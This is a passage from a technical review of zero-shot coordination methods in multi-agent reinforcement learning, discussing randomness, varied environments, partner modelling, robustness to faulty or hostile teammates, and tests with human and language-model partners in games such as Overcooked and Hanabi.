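The cross-play score for two players beat the previous record of 24.30, which came from a much more complicated method. In *Overcooked*, cross-play sometimes kept improving up to ε = 0.5, while earlier studies had used 0.1 at most. In SRPO's Hanabi test, both SRPO and independent training used an ε of 0.001. These results suggest that a higher ε might have improved independent training more than SRPO did, although the test used a smaller deck, so the values are not directly comparable.

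Random play during training can also keep agents from learning a good policy. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob earns the pair 10 points for guessing which it is and loses 10 for a wrong guess. Alice can send one of two signals that have no fixed meaning, give up some points to show Bob the pet, or end the game for 1 point. If she gives up 3 points to show the pet, the pair can earn 7, and training with high ε finds this policy, which is the best one that strangers can share. If she must give up 8, showing the pet would still earn 2, but Alice ends the game instead because Bob acts so randomly during training that she cannot rely on him to guess correctly. Forkel and colleagues found no value of ε that solves this version. They had a similar problem in Yokai, another cooperative card game, where the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only at levels of randomness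 that prevented the agents from learning to play.

The lever game is another case where high randomness fails. When both players choose almost at random, each full-value lever has an expected payoff of about 0.1 and the tenth about 0.09. The agents therefore favor the tenth lever least, although it is the only one strangers could agree on.

### Randomness and free-riding

Qu and colleagues argue that added randomness does not solve free-riding, and the tests of independent training in their gridworld and in Tag support this claim. Forkel and colleagues' theorem does not contradict it, because the theorem assumes that all players have the same payoff, whereas a free-rider avoids a private cost.

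Randomness can fail in the free-rider game. The lopsided equilibria disappear once ε reaches 0.25, where each cook works 55% of the time and nobody makes soup 20% of the time. If the cooks then always take their more likely action, both work, so randomness ends free-riding. But if fetching onions reduces a cook's reward by 0.6, each cook works only 45% of the time at the same ε. If they then always take their more likely action, both wait and nobody makes soup.

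In a symmetric game with two actions, this method picks the best response to a partner who chooses by coin toss, provided ε is high enough. In the stag hunt, that response is the risk-dominant choice, so the hunters choose stag if the hare is worth only 1. With extreme caution, they choose hare even then, and the cooks work at either cost.

### Varied environments with a single partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept the partner the same and varied the task. Their agents trained by self-play, each time in a new kitchen from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable layouts.

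In one small grid game, two agents earn points only if they stand on different green squares. Agents that train on one fixed grid learn a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner from another training run. Agents trained with fictitious co-play did better with new partners but failed when the squares moved. Agents trained on varied grids scored 0.931 with new partners on a grid they had never seen, where a perfect agent would score 0.955.

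In *Overcooked*, Jha and colleagues trained agents with each method for 3 billion steps. They kept the five original kitchens out of the generator, so agents trained in generated kitchens were tested in unfamiliar kitchens with unfamiliar partners. These agents had higher average cross-play scores than agents that had trained in the test kitchens, including those from fictitious co-play and from a method that mixes random actions into the partner's play. The agents from both of those methods scored zero in 100 other kitchens that no agent had seen. Training the generator's agents for another 100 million steps in one of the original kitchens improved their cross-play there but made them worse in new kitchens.

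This result complicates the division between environment uncertainty and strategic uncertainty. Practice in many environments helped agents work with new partners, even though robustness to payoff errors did not protect the stag hunter from an unreliable partner. One likely reason is that a habit like waiting at the top pot is useless in most other kitchens, so the agents have to respond to their partner. Meeting a much wider range of situations may also help, since Gessler and colleagues attributed most of the cross-play gap in *Overcooked* to unfamiliar situations.

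The formal distinction still holds, because these agents never trained with a partner who followed a different rule. A convention that works in every environment can therefore survive. For example, if the position of the 0.9 lever changes in every game, one pair could still learn to pull the leftmost full-value lever and another pair the rightmost.

### State blocking

Training in varied environments requires an environment generator, which a designer may not have. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) get varied partners from a single environment by penalising certain states. They train two policies side by side. The first learns to complete the task while avoiding a blocked state, which changes from game to game and is given to the policy as an input. The second, which is the final agent, trains on the normal task. It plays half the time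 with a copy of itself and half the time with a partner that is avoiding a blocked state, but it isn't given that state as an input.

Blocking a state in one passage produces a partner who walks around the other way, but blocking the place where cooks pick up plates could produce an incompetent partner. The method therefore estimates the loss in value V from blocking each state, and chooses which state to block with probability proportional to exp(−β × loss). β rises from 0 to 1 during training, so all states are equally likely to be chosen at first, and essential states are chosen less often later.

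In one test, four agents had to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Independent training scored 990 in self-play and 77 in cross-play, and fictitious co-play scored 987 and 236. State blocking scored 982 and 957. Kang and colleagues also ran several methods in *Overcooked*, with these cross-play scores:

| Kitchen | Independent training | Fictitious co-play | Varied kitchens | State blocking |
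|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

In Counter Circuit, the score fell from 168 to 38 when the researchers removed the blocked partners, and to 119 when they instead chose blocked states without regard to lost value.

The table also conflicts with Jha and colleagues' results, since fictitious co-play beats training in varied kitchens in three of the four layouts. Agents trained in varied kitchens were at a disadvantage because they had never seen the test kitchens, but they had the same disadvantage in the original study and still did better. Scores for the same method can differ greatly between papers. Independent training scored 10 in Forced Coordination here and 138 in Gessler and colleagues' measurements. Kang and colleagues also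 tuned their method separately for each environment, and did not compare it with other-play or with independent training at a much higher ε. It is therefore unclear whether varying partners or varying environments works better.

### Joint attention

When nothing in a game distinguishes the options, removing arbitrary conventions leaves agents with no way to agree. Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, built a game with this problem. Two players see the same five cards and score 1 if they privately pick the same one. They have seven steps to settle on a card before choosing. Other-play scrambles the colours and positions separately for each player, so no card stands out as the tenth lever did.

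People in this situation might look at a card and check where the other person is looking. The MATE method imitates this. Each agent's network produces a map of how much weight it gives to each part of the image, and its partner receives that map at the next step. A second training objective encourages each agent to attend to the objects its partner will attend to next. MATE keeps other-play's relabelling, so agents cannot simply agree on a colour.

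Agents trained independently always matched with their own partner but did no better than chance with strangers. Agents trained with other-play matched only at chance with both, and high randomness did not help agents match with strangers. MATE agents matched 87% of the time with their training partner and 82% with a stranger, but they fell to chance with strangers when the researchers removed the relabelling, the shared maps or the second objective.

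The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other methods. A player in this game observes only the cards and a marker for the final step, so players can pass information only through the attention map. Without it, agents that treat all the cards alike cannot do better than chance.

In the other two tests, agents can watch each other move. In the apple game, MATE scored 0.446 in cross-play, compared with 0.229 for independent training. In a kitchen where only one cook knows the recipe, MATE scored 132, compared with 125 for high randomness at its best setting, 117 for other-play and 104 for independent training. Its lead over high randomness is well within the uncertainty of the estimates, possibly because the cooks' views overlapped little.

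MATE also depends on partners that share their attention maps. Two agents from different runs of the same program can share them, but another developer's agent might not produce one. A person's gaze could substitute for the map, though Benintendi and colleagues tested only artificial partners.

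## Adjusting to the partner during play

A person's past moves, like their gaze, are a clue to what they will do next. An agent can use those moves to work out what kind of partner it has and adapt, instead of following one cautious policy with everybody. A cautious policy protects the agent from the first move onward, but in the stag hunt the agent also misses the stag with partners who would have hunted it. Identifying the partner can avoid this loss, but it takes time, and the agent may get it wrong.

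Researchers in ad hoc teamwork have long built agents that adjust to their partners during play. According to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026), they traditionally listed the possible types of partner and updated the probability of each as the partner acted. More recently, they have trained neural networks to summarise a partner's policy.

### A hunter who watches its partner

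Suppose a hunter plays many rounds of the stag hunt with the same partner and sees what the partner hunts each time. The partner is either reliable, and hunts stag 90% of the time, or wary, and hunts stag 20% of the time. At first, the hunter thinks there is only a 0.1 probability that the partner is reliable. Bayes' rule updates the odds of "reliable" against "wary" after each move:

new odds = old odds × P(move | reliable) / P(move | wary)

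Seeing the partner hunt stag multiplies the odds that it is reliable by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and seeing it hunt hare multiplies them by 0.1/0.8 = 1/8. Hunting stag with a reliable partner is worth 3.6 on average, which is 1.6 more than hunting hare. With a wary partner it is worth 0.8, which is 1.2 less than hunting hare. Hunting stag is therefore better when the probability that the partner is reliable exceeds 1.2/2.8, or about 0.43.

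| Partner's moves so far | Probability that it is reliable | Probability that it hunts stag next | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.27 | Hare |
| Stag | 0.33 | 0.43 | Hare |
| Stag, stag | 0.69 | 0.68 | Stag |
| Stag, stag, hare | 0.22 | 0.35 | Hare |
| Stag, stag, hare, stag | 0.56 | 0.59 | Stag |

Two stags in a row from the partner justify switching from hare to stag. If the partner is in fact wary, the hunter loses an average of 1.2 points per round after switching. But a wary partner starts with two stags only 4% of the time, and it usually hunts hare in the next round, which sends the hunter back to hare. Averaged over all possible sequences of moves, a hunter with a wary partner wrongly hunts stag for about 0.1 rounds and loses about 0.12 points in total, however long the game lasts. If the hunter could not switch back, it would lose 12 points over ten rounds after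 a wrong switch.

A hunter who waits for evidence loses more points. With a reliable partner, the hunter hunts hare for about 2.8 rounds and loses about 4.5 points in total. That is still much better than always hunting hare, which loses 1.6 points every round with such a partner.

The hunter can also guard against errors in its forecast. As before, a radius r raises the probability of stag that it needs from 0.5 to 0.5 + r:

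| Radius r | Probability of "reliable" it needs | Stags in a row it needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 3 |
| 0.35 | 0.93 | 4 |
| 0.4 or more | Out of reach | Never enough |

A little caution delays cooperation by a round or two. When r is 0.4 or higher, no amount of evidence is enough for the agent to cooperate, because even a partner known to be reliable hunts stag only 90% of the time.

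All of this assumes that the partner does not react to the hunter. Two hunters who follow this rule would start with hare, see only hares from each other, and become more and more certain that the other is wary. They would never hunt a stag, although each would have joined in if the other had started. To change this, one of them would have to hunt stag for a few rounds without evidence that this will earn them more, giving up 2 points a round.

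### Choosing among specialists

In a kitchen, nobody can list the types of partner in advance. An agent that trains with varied partners could in principle learn to tell them apart, since its network can remember what the partner has done. Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* that agents often don't learn to adapt this way, because adapting requires several strategies and a long memory, whereas a single policy that works fairly well with everyone is easier to find.

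The first example is a signalling game with 16 rounds. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four signals. Bob earns 1 point for guessing the number, loses 1 for a wrong guess, and can pass for 0. The number is then revealed. Each Alice has her own code, so a Bob who treats all Alices alike would average −0.5 points per guess and does best to pass every time. If each signal stands for one number, a Bob who remembers the revealed numbers is unsure in at most three rounds, so he can pass in those and score at least 13 points. In the experiment, a single agent trained with all the Alices did about as well as the new method when there were few Alices, but fell behind when there were more.

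The method uses theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and intend. Here this amounts to predicting a partner's next high-level action, such as picking up an onion or putting it in a particular pot. It works as follows:

1. The designer trains ten pairs of agents, giving each agent random extra rewards for events such as picking up a plate, so that they develop different habits.
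2. An algorithm groups the pairs by how well they play with each other. The similarity of two pairs is their total score after swapping partners, divided by their total score with their own partners.
3. For each group, the designer trains one specialist to play well with its members.
4. The designer also trains one prediction network per group, and a general one on all the groups together.
5. In a new game, the agent starts with a random specialist. At every step it compares each group's predictions with those of the general network, adds up the differences since the start of the game, and switches to the specialist whose group has the smallest total.

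The general network has processed the game so far, so its predictions reflect how this partner behaves. A Bayesian approach would instead measure how well each group's network predicted the partner's actions.

Ni and colleagues tested the method in seven *Overcooked* kitchens with ten partners not used in training. It matched or beat a single agent trained with the whole set of training partners in six of the seven kitchens, and in all seven when the agents could see only part of the kitchen. In Counter Circuit, both methods improved as the number of training pairs increased from 5 to 75, but the specialists improved more. Removing either the grouping or the selection of specialists lowered the average score.

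They also ran a method that chooses specialists by Bayesian updating. It matched the actions of the partner's own training partner at least as often as their method did, but its average score was lower. Copying that training partner more often therefore does not guarantee a higher score, perhaps because a few actions matter much more than the rest.

The agent did better when it used the whole history than when it used only recent steps, and it did worse when it could switch specialists less often. The long memory probably helped because the test partners' policies did not change. If a partner is also adapting, its old moves can mislead the agent. The researchers produced the test partners the same way as the training partners, with different random rewards, so the experiment does not show how the agent would handle a partner who fits none of its groups.

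### A partner who is often out of view

Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, study kitchens in which each cook sees only a small square around itself, so it can learn little from moves its partner makes elsewhere. Their method, Predicting Intention of Partner (PIP), addresses two problems this causes. Partners with different habits can look alike in the recorded games used for training, and the agent loses track of where its partner is during play.

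Training has three stages:

1. **Recording.** The researchers train 24 varied policies and record games between all pairs of them.
2. **Generating partners.** A network compresses each recorded game into 16 numbers and learns to reproduce the player's actions from them. Random values of these numbers then produce new partners. To keep different habits apart, the researchers first train a version that receives both players' views, then train a second version, which receives only one view, to produce similar numbers.
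3. **Training the agent.** The agent plays with generated partners. A separate network estimates where the partner is now and where it will be up to 20 steps later, what it will do in the next few steps, and what it tends to do over a longer period. The agent uses these estimates, and a measure of how uncertain the location is, when it chooses its actions.

The separate network learns from the partner's true positions and actions, which the simulator supplies during training. During play, the agent has only its own view.

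The main tests used a cooking game called Burrito, with a 7 × 7-square view and 12 unseen partners per kitchen. The partners had strong preferences for or against particular jobs, such as washing plates. Two of the comparison methods, GAMMA and GOAT, also train with generated partners, and GOAT searches for partners that expose the agent's weaknesses.

| Kitchen | Fictitious co-play | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
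|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 142 | 163 | 166 | 249 |
| Hallway | 57 | 58 | 62 | 78 |
| Forced Coordination | 22 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Ring | 48 | 49 | 77 | 126 |

The lead in Forced Coordination was well within the margin of error. The largest relative gain was in Ring, where the cooks walk around a central block and often lose sight of each other. Yang and colleagues suggest that the narrow loop makes a hidden partner's movements easier to predict.

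In Open, the better partner generator alone raised GAMMA's score by 18 points, and the separate network alone raised it by 20. Together they raised it by 86. A larger network did not help GAMMA, and its score fell to 89 when its own network had to predict the partner's location and action. Keeping the predictions in a separate network therefore seems to matter, although these controls used slightly different prediction targets.

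When the researchers switched off the estimates in a trained agent, its score fell most with the partners who were out of view most often. But hidden partners cannot fully explain PIP's lead. In another test in Open, the researchers gave the agents a full view of the kitchen throughout training and play, while the test partners still had a limited view. PIP scored 256 and GAMMA 143, a larger gap than before. Predicting what a partner will do may be useful even when the agent can see the partner.

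Designers can use PIP only where true positions and actions are available during training, and a real kitchen may not provide them. *RecBayes* (2025) proposes a way to identify teams without the full state or the teammates' actions, even during training.

### Faulty and hostile partners

None of the partners discussed so far tries to cause harm. Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, consider a trained team in which one member may break down or come under an attacker's control. The others don't know which member it is or what its goal now is.

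An earlier method, *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), also gives agents beliefs about which teammate has been compromised, but assumes that a compromised teammate does as much damage as possible. Kazari and Dán instead treat the goal as part of the player's type. Players of type 0 share the team's reward function, and players of every other type have some other reward function. Each member's type stays fixed for the whole game, and the others update their beliefs about it as they play.

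There are infinitely many possible goals, so the method groups them by severity, meaning how much damage the deviating member does to a reference team that does not react:

severity = (V_max − V) / (V_max − V_min)

V_max is the reference team's normal score, V is its score with the deviating member, and V_min is the lowest score that member could cause. If a team normally scores 100 and a saboteur could reduce this to 20, a robot fault that reduces the score to 80 has a severity of 0.25.

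Kazari and Dán divide severity into four bands. For each band, they train an adversary to hurt the current team as much as it can while its severity against the reference team stays within the band. The team trains both with these adversaries and without any. Another network estimates which agent is deviating and in which band, and the team's policy uses this estimate.

If the team knows that the deviation is in band k of K and prepares for the worst adversary in that band, it loses at most k/K × (V_max − V_min) compared with the best response to the adversary it actually faces. In the example, this limit is 20 points for the mildest of four bands and 80 for the most severe. With a single band, the limit would be 80 even for a slightly faulty robot.

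The researchers tested the method in four environments. These are the win rates in a StarCraft battle with five units on the team's side, one of which may deviate:

| Deviating member | Kazari and Dán | Best earlier robust method | Ordinary training | Team trained for this deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Mildest band | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Most severe band | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
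| New to all methods, does as much harm as it can | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| New to all methods, stays close to normal behaviour | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.90 |

The method lost almost no performance when everyone cooperated, and against severe attacks it did nearly as well as a team that knew which attack it was facing. It was weaker against mild or inconspicuous deviations, which may be harder to recognise, and an earlier method did better against them.

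The win rate against the new, maximally harmful attacker fell from 0.72 to 0.33 without beliefs, and to 0.34 when the researchers trained the policy with each adversary's true type instead of an estimate. Kazari and Dán explain that the type records only severity, not what the attacker does. A team that has always known the exact type in training may also rely on it too much when a new attacker fits none of the types.

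The stag hunt shows why hostility calls for a different defence from incompetence. A clumsy partner's mistakes don't depend on when they would hurt most, so the Bayesian hunter soon learns how often they happen. A hostile partner who knows the hunter's rule could hunt stag until the hunter switches to stag, hunt hare in the next round, and then start rebuilding trust. It would have to hunt stag about 1.4 times for each time it hunted hare, so it could leave the hunter with nothing in about 42% of rounds. The hunter would average 1.16 points a round, when always hunting hare guarantees 2. It makes sense to learn an incompetent partner's weaknesses and keep relying on it for the rest, but a hunter with a hostile partner needs a limit on what it can lose while learning.

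A harmless stranger can also look hostile by Kazari and Dán's measure. In the lever game, a partner who always pulls a full-value lever different from the reference team's reduces the team's score to zero. The measure gives this partner a severity of 1, the same as a saboteur, although an agent that copied the partner's lever would earn the full point. The method suits teams whose members share conventions but might go wrong. An agent with an unfamiliar partner should first find out whether the partner would cooperate if the agent changed its own behaviour.

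### Smaller updates for unpredictable partners

The agents above use an already trained policy to identify their partner. Ganguly and colleagues, who showed that aversion to risky returns makes hunters give up the stag sooner, instead propose changing how an agent learns from its partner. Under their rule, a hunter learns less from its stag hunts when its partner is unpredictable, since a hunt may fail only because the partner is exploring.

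The hunter keeps a running estimate p̂ of how often its partner hunts stag. Each time the hunter goes for the stag, it multiplies the resulting update by

f = 1 / (1 + β p̂(1 − p̂))

Updates after hunting hare stay the same, because the hare's payoff does not depend on the partner. The paper writes the factor f as τ, but this report uses τ for caution. When β is 1, f is lowest, at 0.8, if the partner hunts stag half the time, and about 0.92 if the partner hunts stag 90% of the time. The full algorithm also raises β when the hunter's reward falls.

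Ganguly and colleagues state that this lowers the confidence a hunter needs to keep cooperating. A positive factor cannot do this by itself, because it makes an update smaller without changing its direction. The balance between stag and hare can shift only because the factor shrinks one kind of update and not the other.

Whether it shifts depends on the baseline b, the reward with which the hunter compares each result. Let Q be the average payoff of hunting stag and h that of hunting hare. On average, learning moves the hunter toward stag if

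f (Q − b) − (h − b) > 0

If b is the hunter's current average payoff, this condition holds exactly when Q is greater than h, whatever the value of f, so the hunter needs as much confidence as before.

The algorithm sets b to an average of recorded rewards, which may lag behind current rewards. Suppose the payoffs are 4, 0 and 2, and β is 1. If b is still 3.6 from a period of successful cooperation, the hunter moves toward stag as long as its partner hunts stag at least 40% of the time, instead of 50%. But if b has fallen to 1 after many failed hunts, the partner must hunt stag at least 56% of the time. The rule could therefore help a hunter keep cooperating when its partner is temporarily less reliable, but it would also make cooperation harder to restart after many failures.

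The published formula for the new threshold does not include b:

p* − β p*(1 − p*)/Δ

As before, p* is the threshold without caution, and Δ is the difference between hunting stag together and hunting it alone. For small β, the formula is correct only if b happens to be 1 point above the hare's payoff. Two of the three thresholds that Ganguly and colleagues list for β = 1 do not follow from the formula either:

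| Game | Without the rule | Published threshold | Value from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.679 |
| Chicken | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.552 |
| Pure coordination | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

In the stag hunt, the predicted improvement is about 0.02 instead of 0.12.

The experiment compared β = 1, β = −1 and ordinary training over 3,000 episodes of a stag hunt. With β = 1, which shrinks the stag updates, the agent hunted stag more than 92% of the time even in noisy tests. With β = −1, which enlarges them, it hunted stag about 10% of the time, and with ordinary training it did so about 63 to 75% of the time.

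Ganguly and colleagues label β inconsistently. In the theory they describe a positive β as risk-averse, but in the main experiment they label β = 1 "risk-seeking" and β = −1 "risk-averse". They reverse the labels again in a further test, which they present as support for their earlier argument, and in that test agents with β = 1 and 2 cooperated only about half the time under heavy noise. If β means the same thing in both tests, the results conflict, but in the further test it may instead stand for aversion to risky returns.

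The main experiment shows that changing the relative size of stag and hare updates can strongly affect what an agent learns, but it does not test the central idea that the size should depend on how predictable the partner is. The opponent's strategy was drawn at random at each step and favoured neither action on average, so p̂ should stay near 0.5 and f near 0.8. Shrinking every stag update by a fixed 20% might have worked just as well.

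The opponent also did not learn, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether two learning agents can sustain cooperation. Hunting stag more often was not necessarily better for the agent. In the stag hunt from the table, hunting stag together yields 5, hunting it alone yields −5, and hunting hare yields 2. Against an opponent who hunts stag half the time, an agent with those payoffs would average 0 from stag and 2 from hare, so an agent that kept hunting stag would have failed to adjust to its partner.

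## Tests with human partners and language-model agents

Most of the test partners so far were artificial, and many were trained with the same method as the agent being tested. Once deployed, an agent will work with people and with other developers' agents, some built on language models. Success with artificial test partners does not always carry over to these new partners.

### When the strangers are too alike

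Agents from separate runs of one training program share a network design, a reward and a training schedule, so they may also behave alike. If they do, high cross-play scores can hide a weakness like the one Lauffer and colleagues found in their cooks that moved clockwise.

Low cross-play scores can also be misleading. Gessler and colleagues traced most of the gap between self-play and cross-play scores in the original *Overcooked* kitchens to unfamiliar situations by training agents from more varied starting points. Ten times during training, they let all pairs in a group of ten agents play together, saved every tenth state, and used these states as starting points for further self-play. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, so it could not learn other agents' conventions.

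| Kitchen | Cross-play, standard | Cross-play, varied starts | Gap to self-play, standard | Gap to self-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 96 | 198 | 118 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 138 | 193 | 61 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 59 | 140 | 104 | 44 |

Gessler and colleagues conclude that these kitchens are a poor benchmark for coordination with strangers. The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where 87% of the gap disappeared. Only 40% disappeared in Coordination Ring, so clashing conventions could still explain some of the remaining gap there. The saved states also came from the agents later used as test partners, so a different kind of partner might still create situations that the trained agents had never practised.

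This also matters for cautious training, because an adversary leads an agent into situations it would not otherwise face. Part of SRPO's gain in the kitchen task could therefore come from more varied practice rather than from caution.

OvercookedV2, Gessler and colleagues' replacement benchmark, makes the cooks depend on information from each other. Each cook sees only nearby squares, there are several recipes, and usually only one cook can see which recipe the customer wants. The three kitchens in the next table differ in how that cook can pass on the recipe. In the first, it can press a button that displays the recipe, but loses some points for doing so. In the second, both cooks see a signal after a correct delivery, so unfamiliar partners have to work out a code as they play. In the third, the cook can only convey the recipe by starting to cook while its partner watches. Wrong deliveries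 lose points, so scores can be negative. Each cell gives the self-play score, then the cross-play score.

| Kitchen | Self-play training | Varied starts | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 154, −55 | 156, −17 | 122, 4 | 64, 46 |
| Delivery signal | 194, −30 | 137, −12 | 175, −11 | 95, 23 |
| Demonstration | 172, 36 | 170, 112 | 149, 47 | 22, 1 |

Varied starts still help in the demonstration kitchen, but cross-play scores in the other two kitchens remain below zero. No method's score with unseen partners comes close to the other methods' best self-play scores.

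### Three measures of success with strangers

Papers report success with strangers in at least three ways: the average score with strangers, the share of the self-play score that an agent retains with them, and the worst score over all partners. In this invented example, each measure favours a different agent:

| Agent | Own partner | Strangers | Average with strangers | Share retained | Worst score |
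|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 180, 150, 0 | **110** | 55% | 0 |
| B | 60 | 60, 60, 60 | 60 | **100%** | 60 |
| C | 150 | 100, 100, 70 | 90 | 60% | **70** |

B retains a larger share because its self-play score was low to begin with. Real results can show the same pattern. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, Kang and colleagues measured 40 points in self-play and 64 in cross-play for MEP, a method that trains a population of partners and rewards them for varied behaviour. Independently trained agents scored 500 in self-play and 499 in cross-play. MEP therefore retained 160% of its self-play score and independent training just under 100%, although the independently trained agents scored almost eight times as much in cross-play. In Counter Circuit, fictitious co-play went from 103 in self-play to 107 in cross-play, and state blocking went from 246 to 168. State blocking retained only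 68% of its score but was still 61 points ahead in cross-play.

Subtracting the cross-play score from the self-play score has the same weakness as dividing them, because agents that score poorly with unseen partners can still look better on the measure. In OvercookedV2's demonstration kitchen, fictitious co-play had an average gap of 25 points, compared with 54 for agents trained with varied starts, even though its cross-play score was only 1 and theirs was 112.

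Both ways of comparing with self-play make cautious agents look better than they are in games like the stag hunt, as in Gonzales and colleagues' test with an unreliable partner. The worst score avoids this problem, but it depends heavily on which partners are in the test set, and with only a few games per partner it can be due more to chance than to a poor match.

### People in the kitchen

Forty people played with the agents that Kang and colleagues had trained. Each person played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven methods in each of the five original kitchens. They did not know which method they were playing with, and the order varied. State blocking had the highest score in all five kitchens. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery and the highest average rating, on a scale from 1 to 7, for how well the person and the AI had coordinated as a team.

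The results for the other methods are more surprising. The next table compares cross-play scores, averaged over the five kitchens, with deliveries per game in the human trial. E3T mixes random actions into the partner's play.

| Method | Cross-play score | Deliveries with a person |
|---|---|---|
| State blocking | 279 | 2.9 |
| Fictitious co-play | 224 | 1.4 |
| Independent training | 154 | 1.2 |
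| GAMMA | 153 | 1.4 |
| E3T | 126 | 2.6 |
| MEP | 108 | 2.1 |

State blocking leads in both columns, but by much less with people. E3T is fifth in cross-play and second with people, while fictitious co-play drops from second to a tie for fourth. Asymmetric Advantages has a large influence on the cross-play averages because its scores are so high, but E3T would still be fifth without it. One likely reason for the reshuffle is that in cross-play each method meets agents from its own other runs, so the methods face different partners. The people were the same for all of them. (The delivery counts may leave out soups that the person delivered, so they are only a rough guide to team scores.)

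The two methods with the most deliveries in this trial, state blocking and E3T, both prepared their agents for partners who deviate, which may have helped. State blocking borrows two features from E3T: its training partners sometimes act at random, and the agent predicts their next action. But Kang and colleagues removed parts of their method only in tests with artificial partners, so it is unclear which part helped with people.

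### Where scores and preferences part ways

Yang and colleagues recruited 66 people to play Burrito, the cooking game in which players see only their surroundings. After a tutorial, each person played one two-minute game with each of three unnamed agents, rated it on a scale from 1 to 7, and then ranked all three.

| | GAMMA | GOAT | PIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 356 | 370 | 476 |
| People who ranked it first | 10 | 8 | 48 |
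| Rating for coordination | 3.68 | 3.26 | 5.01 |
| Rating for predictability | 3.33 | 3.11 | 4.83 |
| Overall rating | 3.45 | 3.18 | 5.27 |

PIP, which predicts where a hidden partner is and what it will do, did best on every measure. GOAT scored slightly higher than GAMMA, but fewer people ranked it first, and its average rating was lower in all six survey categories. The difference in their scores is smaller than the standard errors, which are about 20 points, and Yang and colleagues tested only PIP's lead over each of the other agents for significance. The safest reading is that people liked GOAT a little less than GAMMA, although the two performed about equally well.

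GOAT is the closest thing to a cautious agent in either trial. It uses the same kind of partner generator as GAMMA, but an adversary picks the partners with whom the agent has the most regret, whereas GAMMA picks them at random. In play with people, the adversary's selection brought no clear gain in score and no gain in popularity. However, GOAT guards against regret rather than low payoffs, so the result may not extend to SRPO or to agents that play an RQE, which neither trial included.

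### Hanabi with people and their stand-ins

In an earlier trial, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) tested two AI agents with live Hanabi players. People played with strangers under random usernames, and the agents waited before each move so that their speed would not reveal that they were AI. Both agents were better partners overall than human experts with more than 500 hours of play. Experts still did clearly better with other experts, while the agents tended to do better with less experienced players. These differences are uncertain because each group had few games, but they make sense if experts share conventions that casual players do not know.

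Trials with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built four artificial stand-ins for human Hanabi players, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. They first trained networks to imitate moves from about 148,000 games on a website for Hanabi players. With imitation alone, the networks scored zero in 71% of three-player games. The researchers then trained them further by self-play, with a KL penalty, like SRPO's, for moving away from the imitated behaviour. This cut zero scores to 0.3%.

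Other researchers can register an agent for 1,000 games with the stand-ins, which stay on a private server so that nobody can train against them. The first results, out of 25 points, were:

| Agent | Two players, average | Two players, median | Three players, average | Three players, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to an imitator | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
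| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Independent training | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |

Off-belief learning, a method designed to avoid arbitrary conventions, ranked first in the two-player games without using any data from human games. The imitator in the second row learned from the small set of 3,079 games that the researchers made public.

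A Hanabi team that makes three mistakes scores zero, even if it had played well until then. Other-play and fictitious co-play have almost the same average score with two players, but other-play's higher median suggests that it often plays well and sometimes fails badly.

The stand-ins are imperfect models of one group of human players. Their most likely move matched the human's in 63% of two-player situations and about 43% of three-player ones. All the recorded games follow one family of conventions, although players mix its techniques in different ways. For now, a high score shows that an agent fits in with this community's style. Dizdarević and colleagues say that the final test of the stand-ins has to be direct play with humans.

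### Language models with a shared goal

DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before it answers, played Hanabi without any training in the game. With two players, a description of the website's conventions nearly doubled its average score. With three, the description made almost no difference, and the model scored higher than every trained agent in the table. It played only 100 games in each setting.

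The model's median two-player score was zero, so at least half of its games ended in failure. Since its mean was 9.91, it must have averaged about 20 in the other games, close to the scores of the best trained agents. It could evidently play well when it understood its partner. More caution in interpreting hints might have saved some of the failed games, but the researchers did not test this.

In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), one Grok 3 Mini agent played Hanabi in teams with one to four o4-mini agents. In self-play, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini 11.3. The mixed teams scored between these two averages, whereas conventionally trained agents often fail almost completely with strangers. The researchers call this evidence preliminary. The models may play in similar ways because they learned from similar human texts, without the private codes that agents invent when trained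 in self-play.

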